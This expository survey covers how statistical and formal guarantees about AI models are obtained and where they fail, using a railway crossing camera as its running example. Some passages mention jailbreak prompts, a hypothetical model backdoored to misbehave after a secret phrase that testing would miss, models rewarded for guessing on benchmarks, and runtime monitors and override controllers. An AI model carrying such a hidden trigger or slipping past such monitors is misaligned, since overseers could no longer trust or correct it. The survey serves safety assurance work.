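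A model that always abstains is truthful but useless, so a guarantee should also state how many questions the model answers. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that a model cannot always be both truthful and able to answer a given set of questions. No program can answer "yes" to every sentence that a standard theory of arithmetic can prove and "no" to every sentence it can refute, even if it may abstain on all the others. If one could, the set of sentences it answered "yes" to would include every provable sentence and no refutable one, and logicians have long known that no program can compute such a set.

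This limit applies to programs that must always stop. A program that searches for proofs and refutations at the same time eventually finds one for every sentence that can be proved or refuted, but it runs forever on the others. The limit also disappears for simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone. Imamura points out that the theorem gives no estimate of how often real models make mistakes.

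Developers have often rewarded models for guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

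Their remedy is to state the penalty for errors in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, answering raises a model's expected score only when its probability of being right exceeds $t$. For $t=0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, so a model with an 80 per cent chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point if it answered.

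Kalai and colleagues gave such instructions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. A model's decision to answer was therefore not a reliable basis for a guarantee. Scores improved when each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed.

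### Filtering the claims in an answer

Engineers can instead use labelled data to set the threshold for abstaining. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies conformal prediction to the separate claims in an answer.

1. Collect questions like those the model will meet, and let the model answer them.
2. Split each answer into claims and score each claim, for example by how often it recurs when the model answers the same question again.
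3. Have people mark the false claims. For each question, record the lowest threshold that would remove all of them.
4. With 99 questions and a permitted failure rate of 10 per cent, take the 90th smallest of these thresholds. Remove every claim in a new answer that scores below it.

If the new question is exchangeable with the other 99, the probability that the filtered answer contains no false claim is at least 90 per cent. On biographies, general-knowledge questions and mathematics problems, Mohri and Hashimoto obtained guarantees of 80 to 90 per cent while keeping most of the original text.

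An empty answer counts as correct, so a poor model can meet the guarantee by having all its claims removed. The railway should therefore also report how many claims remain. If the model confidently repeats a common misconception and the annotators wrongly mark it as true, the threshold will be too low, as it was for the dusk photographs.

The guarantee holds on average over questions. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) adapts it to different kinds of question, accepting a lower probability for hard ones so that the filter does not delete nearly everything. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles and colleagues, 2025) deals with arguments in which one step depends on another. Removing a wrong step can leave later steps without support, so the method keeps a step only with the steps it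 relies on. At a target of 90 per cent, it kept at least 80 per cent of the original claims.

### Certificates over distributions of prompts

Conformal filtering needs a sample of real questions. An engineer worried about a particular kind of prompt can instead construct a distribution of such prompts and bound the failure rate on it. In *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) take questions that differ only in the group of people they mention and put random text in front of them. Some of this text comes from known jailbreaks, prompts that cause a model to ignore its restrictions. A program then judges whether the answers treat the groups differently, and the exact binomial calculation converts the number of failures into a confidence interval for the failure rate.

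The method needs no access to the weights, so it works for commercial models. With few samples, the interval it gives is wide. If none of 50 random prompts produces a biased response, the 95 per cent interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 7.1 per cent. If five do, it runs from about 3 to 22 per cent.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, 2025) extend the method to conversations in which each question leads at random to a related one. For the worst model they tested, the lower bound on the probability of a catastrophic response was as high as 70 per cent. A high lower bound is strong evidence of a problem if the judging program is accurate. A low upper bound is weaker evidence of safety, because it applies only to the constructed distribution of prompts, and users may write quite different ones.

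### Outputs too rare to sample

A response that occurs once in 100 million prompts would almost never appear in such a sample, but a widely used model could produce it every day. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate such probabilities for small transformers with one, two or four layers. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely next token. They chose tokens for which this event had a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000, as measured with about four billion model runs. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

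One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution $q$ that makes the rare output more common, and corrects for the change:

$$P_{x\sim p}(\text{failure})=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\Big[\mathbf 1[\text{failure}]\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\Big]$$

If one input in 100 drawn from $q$ fails, and each failing input is 10,000 times as common under $q$ as under $p$, the failure probability under $p$ is one in a million. A second approach fits a distribution to the numbers inside the network on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the rare event. Importance sampling did better than this extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling.

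These estimates have no proved error bound. Importance sampling can miss a whole class of failures if $q$ rarely produces them, and multi-level splitting has the same weakness. Extrapolation does not need to find a failing input, but it requires the fitted distribution to be accurate far beyond the observed data.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of the unwanted response to each test prompt, then extrapolate how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it may fail when attackers start sharing a new jailbreak.

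### Claims that certification is impossible

NIST (2026), the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The preprint *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) claims more broadly that no procedure can be sound, complete and fast at once in certifying that a system is aligned, meaning that it behaves as it should on all inputs. A complete procedure certifies every aligned system, and a fast one has a running time that grows only polynomially with the number of parameters.

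The first barrier is computational. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and for systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for all programs. Agarwal concedes that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so Rice's theorem does not apply to them. A model with 100,000 possible tokens and room for 1,000 of them has about $10^{5000}$ possible inputs, which is a finite number but far too many to test.

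Both results concern the worst case over all systems. Rice's theorem also applies to human-written programs, yet people still verify particular ones, such as the repaired TimSort. A developer needs a proof for only one model and can choose an architecture that makes the proof easier. The first barrier rules out a fast verifier that settles every case, but it does not show that any particular model is impossible to verify.

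The second barrier is statistical. A fast procedure can query a system on only finitely many inputs, and a misaligned system might match an aligned one on all of them. This step assumes that such a pair of systems exists for any finite set of inputs. The assumption fails when the whole input space is finite, because two systems that agree on every input behave identically. This exception helps a tester little when there are $10^{5000}$ possible inputs, because the tester can still query only a tiny fraction of them.

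A more serious gap is that the proof assumes the verifier has access only to the system's outputs, but Agarwal's definition gives it the system itself, including its parameters. In the paper's main example, a system outputs 1 when its input exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. A verifier that reads $\theta$ can check alignment by comparing it with 0.05. Verifiers for ReLU networks also read the weights, so the second barrier does not apply to them.

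Even a tester who sees only outputs can do better in this example than the theorem suggests, because one query at 0.05 distinguishes a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06. Agarwal's lower bound on the uncovered cases holds because the proof places the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the tester has chosen the queries, but a real tester knows the requirement before choosing them. The bound also applies only to testers who choose queries deterministically. The probability that 500 random queries all miss the interval between 0.04 and 0.06 is about 0.00004.

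Agarwal adds an experiment with a network of two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, trained to output at least 0.5 throughout a square. Interval bound propagation certified up to 49 per cent of the square but failed on the whole square. This demonstrates only that interval bounds are loose, though the paper presents it as confirmation of the theory. A network of this size has at most 529 linear regions, so a complete verifier could check the whole square.

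The second barrier does hold for outside testers of large language models, who cannot read the weights and have far too many possible prompts to try. If a developer had trained a model to misbehave only after one secret phrase, ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it. Agarwal asks anyone making a safety claim to state which of the three properties it gives up, which inputs it covers and what it leaves out. The railway, for example, might claim that at most 10 per cent of its model's filtered answers contain a false statement, on average over questions like those its engineers asked last year. It would also have to state that nobody has tested questions from people trying to mislead the model.

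## Keeping a guarantee valid in a working system

A guarantee about a model covers one set of weights, one source of inputs and one definition of failure. At the level crossing, the model also depends on a camera, a radio link and a train's brakes. Any of these can fail, or change after the engineers finish their proofs and tests.

### From the model to the system

The railway wants a train to stop whenever a person is on the track. Suppose the camera model misses a person for the whole ten seconds at most once in 1,000 cases, the radio link loses the alarm at most once in 10,000, and the brakes fail at most once in 10,000. If each bound holds with 99 per cent confidence, then

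$$P(\text{the train does not stop})\ \le\ 0.001+0.0001+0.0001=0.0012$$

with at least 97 per cent confidence. The sum is valid whether or not the failures are independent.

Whether two failures are independent matters when an accident requires both. Suppose the camera raises the alarm late on 5 per cent of occasions, the rails are slippery on 5 per cent, and the train fails to stop in time only when both happen. If the two problems are independent, they coincide on 0.25 per cent of occasions. If heavy rain causes both, they could coincide on 5 per cent, which is 20 times as often.

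Bensalem and colleagues offer two ways to write the camera's part of a system requirement. A model-level statement bounds the error over all possible next inputs, and an instance-level statement bounds it for the current input. They consider the model-level statement sufficient if the camera's failures are unrelated to those of other components. If the failures are related, for example because heavy rain affects both the camera and the brakes, they recommend the instance-level statement, which is harder to establish because it needs evidence about that specific input.

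A guarantee can also lapse if someone replaces the model. The railway's language model may run on a supplier's servers, and the supplier could send some questions to a cheaper model without anyone noticing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds, and generating replies with proofs takes about 72 times as much work per graphics processor as ordinary use. The proof shows that a reply came from the weights the railway tested, but not that the reply is correct.

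### When the inputs change

Suppose the railway tested the crossing model in summer on 15,000 photographs, 750 of them taken at night. The model got 14 of the daytime photographs and 30 of the night ones wrong. For these 44 errors, the exact binomial upper bound on the error rate is 0.38 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This calculation is correct, but it applies only to the summer mix of day and night photographs. In December, half the photographs are taken at night. If the error rates by day and by night stay the same, the overall rate rises to about 2 per cent, more than five times the bound.

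If the engineers know how the mix has changed, they can correct the estimate without collecting new photographs. Let $D$ be the old distribution and $D'$ the new one. Reweighting applies the same correction as importance sampling and counts each test photograph according to how much more common its kind has become:

$$\hat p'=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1[\text{error on }x_i],\qquad w(x)=\frac{D'(x)}{D(x)}$$

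Each night photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10, and each daytime one gets 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53. The estimate is (30 × 10 + 14 × 0.53)/15,000, or 2.05 per cent.

The new estimate depends mostly on 750 photographs, so it is less certain than the old one. If the railway bounds the day and night rates separately and then averages them, it gets an upper bound of about 2.9 per cent. A fresh sample of 15,000 December photographs with the same error rate would give a bound of about 2.3 per cent. A railway that does not know the new mix exactly can use a cruder bound. If no kind of picture has become more than ten times as common, the error rate can be at most ten times the old one, which is at most 3.8 per cent.

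Reweighting fails for inputs that the old sample did not contain. If a tenth of the December pictures show snow and no summer picture did, $w(x)$ is infinite for the snowy pictures. Without other evidence, the railway must allow for the model being wrong on all of them, and the bound rises from 2.9 to about 12.6 per cent.

It also fails when the right answer changes for the same input. The stopping-distance network's intervals extended 18 metres on either side of its estimate and covered 95 per cent of trains. Suppose the calibration runs all took place on clean rails, and in autumn fallen leaves lengthen every stop by 15 metres. If the network's errors on clean rails follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the intervals now contain the true distance for only about 63 per cent of trains. Reweighting the calibration runs by their inputs can't correct this, because the inputs are speed,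 weight and slope, and none of them has changed.

Recalibration restores the coverage. With 99 measured stops on leafy rails, the railway would use the 95th smallest score, about 30 metres, as its new threshold. The intervals again contain the true distance for 95 per cent of trains in those conditions, but they are much wider. If the railway first learns from other measured stops to add 15 metres to each estimate, the threshold returns to about 18 metres.

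The night pictures are also easier to notice than the leaves, because the railway can count night pictures without labelling any of them. The leaves don't affect the network's inputs, so the railway will learn of that problem only if it keeps measuring some real stops.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that this weakness undermines most proposals to regulate AI by testing. A car that protects its passengers in a crash test at 56 kilometres an hour should also protect them at lower speeds, because Newton's second law relates the test to those crashes. Deep learning has no such law. The paper gives the example of a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help" and no safe one does, the toy can pass by reacting to that word, and it will then explain how to build a bomb to a child who asks without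 using it. The paper concludes that nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour.

That argument goes too far for future cases from the same source as the test. The binomial bound needs no causal theory. If the test questions were drawn at random from what children actually ask, a toy that reacted only to "help" would probably fail. The argument is much stronger for cases from a different source. A causal law might let the railway infer from pictures of rain how the model will do in snow, but no one has found such a law.

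### A monitor made of boxes

Because its inputs will change, a system needs a way to recognise unfamiliar ones while it is running. Bensalem and colleagues propose a runtime monitor that compares each new decision with recorded ones.

1. Engineers run the network on recorded cases. For each case, they keep the input or the network's internal values, and note whether the decision was right.
2. They group similar cases and enclose each group in a box, which is a range for every value. Positive boxes represent good decisions and negative boxes represent bad ones.
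3. In use, the monitor accepts a decision if its values fall in a positive box and rejects it if they fall in a negative one.

For example, with two internal values, one box might cover 0.2 to 0.4 for the first and 0.7 to 0.9 for the second. A photograph with values 0.3 and 0.8 falls inside this box, but one with values 0.3 and 0.5 does not. The guarantee does not apply to inputs outside the confirmed boxes.

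The guarantee has two levels. For each box $b$, the engineers bound the probability $\mathrm{err}_b$ that a decision in the box is not what the box indicates:

$$P\big(\mathrm{err}_b\le\varepsilon_b\big)>1-\delta_b$$

They also estimate how likely a future input is to fall in one of the confirmed boxes. Bensalem and colleagues state that a combined guarantee should bound the error over the whole operational distribution by $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, but they leave its derivation to future work.

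A simple version follows from adding up the boxes. If $p_b$ is the probability that an input falls in positive box $b$, and the boxes do not overlap, then

$$P(\text{accepted and wrong})=\sum_b p_b\,\mathrm{err}_b\ \le\ \sum_b p_b\,\varepsilon_b$$

and all the box bounds hold together with confidence of at least $1-\sum_b\delta_b$. Suppose there are 100 positive boxes, and the railway checks 300 fresh cases in each without finding an error. For 95 per cent confidence overall, each $\delta_b$ has to be 0.0005, which gives $\varepsilon_b\approx2.5$ per cent. At most 2.5 per cent of accepted decisions are then wrong.

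The 2.5 per cent bound holds however the mix of boxes changes, as long as the pictures within each box remain of the same kind. If the 30,000 checked cases were instead a single random sample of accepted decisions, again without an error, the bound would be 0.01 per cent, 250 times lower. However, that bound would depend on how often each box occurs. If one box in a hundred has an error rate of 1 per cent, the others have none and all are equally common, the overall rate is exactly 0.01 per cent. When most pictures fall into that one box in winter, the overall rate rises towards 1 per cent and the single bound is false.

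Bensalem and colleagues suggest calculating a bound for each box from the known points inside it. Those same points determined where the box lies, so a valid bound needs either new cases or an adjustment for using the points to place the box. After retraining the model, engineers have to build and test the boxes again.

The monitor can also reject too much. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a monitor that rejects everything would make any network safe but sacrifice its performance. If 9,000 of 10,000 fresh pictures fall in the boxes, then at 95 per cent confidence, at most about 10.5 per cent of future pictures will fall outside. Some unfamiliar pictures will also fall inside. A picture of a person covered in snow may produce the same internal values as one of an empty track, and the monitor would then accept the answer "no person".

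### A simple controller that can overrule a learned one

When a monitor raises a warning, something else has to take over. Engineers often use a Simplex architecture, in which a learned controller runs the system as long as a simple, verified controller could still take over and keep it safe.

Suppose a learned controller sets the train's speed to save energy and keep to the timetable. The requirement is that the train must not enter the crossing unless sensors confirm that the gates are closed. Let $d$ be the distance to the crossing, $v$ the speed, $a$ the greatest possible acceleration and $b$ the least braking that the engineers can count on. Until the gates have closed, a short program checks once every $\tau$ seconds whether

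$$d\ \ge\ v\tau+\tfrac12a\tau^2+\frac{(v+a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

The first two terms add up to the farthest the train can travel before the next check, and the last term is the distance it would then need to stop. At 30 metres per second, with $\tau=1$, $a=0.5$ and $b=0.75$, the right side is about 650 metres. The proof is by induction.

1. Assume that the train can stop before the crossing at the start of a given second.
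2. If at least 650 metres remain, the learned controller keeps control. Even if it accelerates as hard as possible, the train can still stop when the second is over.
3. If less remains, the simple controller brakes at once. The train can stop, by the assumption in step 1.

The train can therefore always stop if it could at the start. The proof does not use the learned controller's weights, so the railway can retrain the controller as often as it likes.

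The proof holds only if the brakes are as strong as assumed. If wet leaves reduce the braking from 0.75 to 0.6 metres per second squared and the simple controller takes over with 620 metres left, the train reaches the crossing at about 45 kilometres an hour. A lower value of $b$ would prevent this, but trains would then brake earlier on dry days too.

The design works because trusted sensors can measure whether the gates are closed. They can't detect someone who ducks under a closed gate, and no simple verified program can find that person in a photograph. The railway can let the camera stop trains but never clear them to proceed. The camera's mistakes then can't break the guarantee about the gates, though they can still lead to the death of the person underneath. The design also requires a safe way to stop, which a train approaching a crossing usually has and an aircraft in flight does not.

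### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and co-authors extended this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. For a probabilistic world model $W$ and a specification $\varphi$, the guarantee would be

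$$P_W(\text{the system violates }\varphi)\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

The proposal grades each part by how much assurance it gives. The world model can be missing, learned but impossible to inspect, or, at the highest grade, a verified abstraction of physics. Verification ranges from no checks, through testing and estimated probabilities, to a formal proof. A developer can therefore aim for a guarantee between a test score and an absolute proof. In 2024 the British research agency ARIA opened Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on this approach led by Dalrymple.

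Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing program, objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. If that work is needed anyway, he would rather examine the possible threats directly. A wrong world model can make the proved failure rate far too low. Suppose the railway proves a failure probability of one in a million per train, using a world model in which nobody crosses after the gates have closed. If someone does cross in front of one train in 10,000 and the system does not detect them, the real rate is about 100 times the proved one.

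Hatfield-Dodds's sharpest example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to provide a proof that the DNA they make is safe for people. Biologists do not yet know what all of human DNA does, and he estimates that such a proof would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He also considers the weights of even a small language model far too large for verifiers to handle usefully.

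Andrew Dickson makes the related objection that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which a proof about the real world could start. Omohundro replies that physicists do know the fundamental laws behind everyday events, and that engineering disciplines have formal models and design rules based on them. He also says critics are wrong to assume that arbitrary software or machines must be verified, because engineers can design new ones so that a proof is possible. An untrusted AI system could then supply a design and a proof that the design is safe, and a small trusted program would check the proof before anyone used the design.

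The appeal to physics is the weaker part of this reply. Engineers measure the friction of wet leaves rather than derive it from particle physics, so the result is a statistical claim that may fail when the distribution changes. The argument about design is much stronger, and the speed controller is a small example of it. But it applies only to the parts of a system that engineers can specify, such as a gate redesigned so that a sensor confirms when it is closed, and not to pedestrians.

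Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software. But he doubts that this can replace work on the safety of learned models, because explicit programs will not match machine learning at the tasks it does best. Some learned models and their risks will therefore remain.

### What proofs of ordinary software reached in 2026

Omohundro's expectation that AI would make proofs easy to produce has begun to come true for ordinary programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal-methods company. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and concern the compiled code, which is what a processor executes.

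The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 points where a test enters a library. They show that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

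The attempt also exposed errors that years of testing had missed. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, from the Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина, describes one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired the errors it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs. A separate program, the proof assistant Rocq, checked the proofs, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning.

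The same site lists the limits Anthropic gives. Each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in the proof. The programs run on a single thread, contain all the code they need, and use the RISC-V processor design in a modelled version of Linux. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors. The security firm Zellic has since announced a proof about a complete x86 program under Linux, which it believes is the first published proof of its kind (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

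Errors can also lie just outside what a proof covers. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a verified version of zlib, a common library for compressing data. In 105 million runs, the verified code had no memory errors, according to a summary at jmason.ie (2026). The test still found two bugs in parts the proofs didn't cover. One was a memory error in the runtime, the software that every Lean program relies on.

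"Does not crash" is also a weak requirement, since an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would meet it. A stronger proof needs a definition of the correct output. Some fields can supply one, such as cryptography, which already has libraries of mathematical specifications. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) prove the correctness of cryptographic code in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the right model and assumptions.

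An experiment with known bugs gives an idea of how much the specification matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic errors, each of which breaks a rule the program should follow. When the model had to work out the rules from the code and then attempt informal proofs, it found 8 errors. When the researchers supplied the rules, it found all 21. Some of the older errors may have appeared in the model's training data, but that applies to both conditions.

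Nobody can supply the corresponding rule for the crossing camera, because it would require a definition of "person" in terms of pixels. A proof of the kind that Anthropic published could establish that the program running the network never crashes on a photograph under 64 megabytes, which would be worth having because a crashed camera detects no one. But even with a correct proof, the same program could report an empty track when a person is in the middle of it. A cheaper or more capable prover wouldn't solve this, because it would still need the missing definition.

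A second difference is that programmers give a decoder's variables a purpose, such as counting the bytes left in a buffer, and a proof can follow that purpose step by step. A network's weights come with no such explanation. To write compact proofs for small transformers, researchers first had to work out what the weights were doing, and whatever their explanation left out loosened the bound.

### What aviation and road-vehicle guidance asks for

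Older safety standards, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles, deal mainly with hazards that arise when a component malfunctions. A camera model that fails to detect a person in a dark coat has not malfunctioned in this sense, because its hardware and software worked as designed. As Bensalem and colleagues explain, ISO 21448 addresses hazards that come from limited performance or an incomplete specification.

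Under ISO 21448, developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They have to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe, then search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. For the crossing, dusk would be a known hazardous scenario once tests had shown a high miss rate, while a spider's web across the lens would be unknown until someone thought of it or found one. Because the list of known scenarios will never be complete, the standard calls for evidence that the missing ones are rare.

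ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this approach to AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the learned component from those of the vehicle, set requirements for the data, and present an argument that connects the evidence to the claim of safety. Once the vehicle is on the road, they have to watch for changes that would invalidate the argument.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance". Its 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work with them. Applicants must define the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system may operate) and show that the data represent those conditions. They must also quantify how well performance carries over to new inputs and monitor whether the system is still within its domain. A railway that followed this guidance might exclude snow from the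 domain and close the crossing to road traffic whenever it snowed.

These documents leave much to the developer's judgement, and none requires a proof that the model is correct on every input. In 2023 Bensalem and colleagues complained that standards and guidelines gave only high-level principles and left the concrete methods open to interpretation.

Stanovsky and colleagues would go further and require a person to approve the decisions of any high-risk deep learning system. For low-risk uses, they would have developers describe how the system can fail and tell users that nobody can fully prevent such failures. Human approval suits a system that makes a few important decisions a day, such as whether to grant bail. At the crossing, a person who checked only the 10.5 per cent of pictures that may fall outside the monitor's boxes would still have about 90,000 to check a day, and often couldn't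 give an answer before the train arrived.
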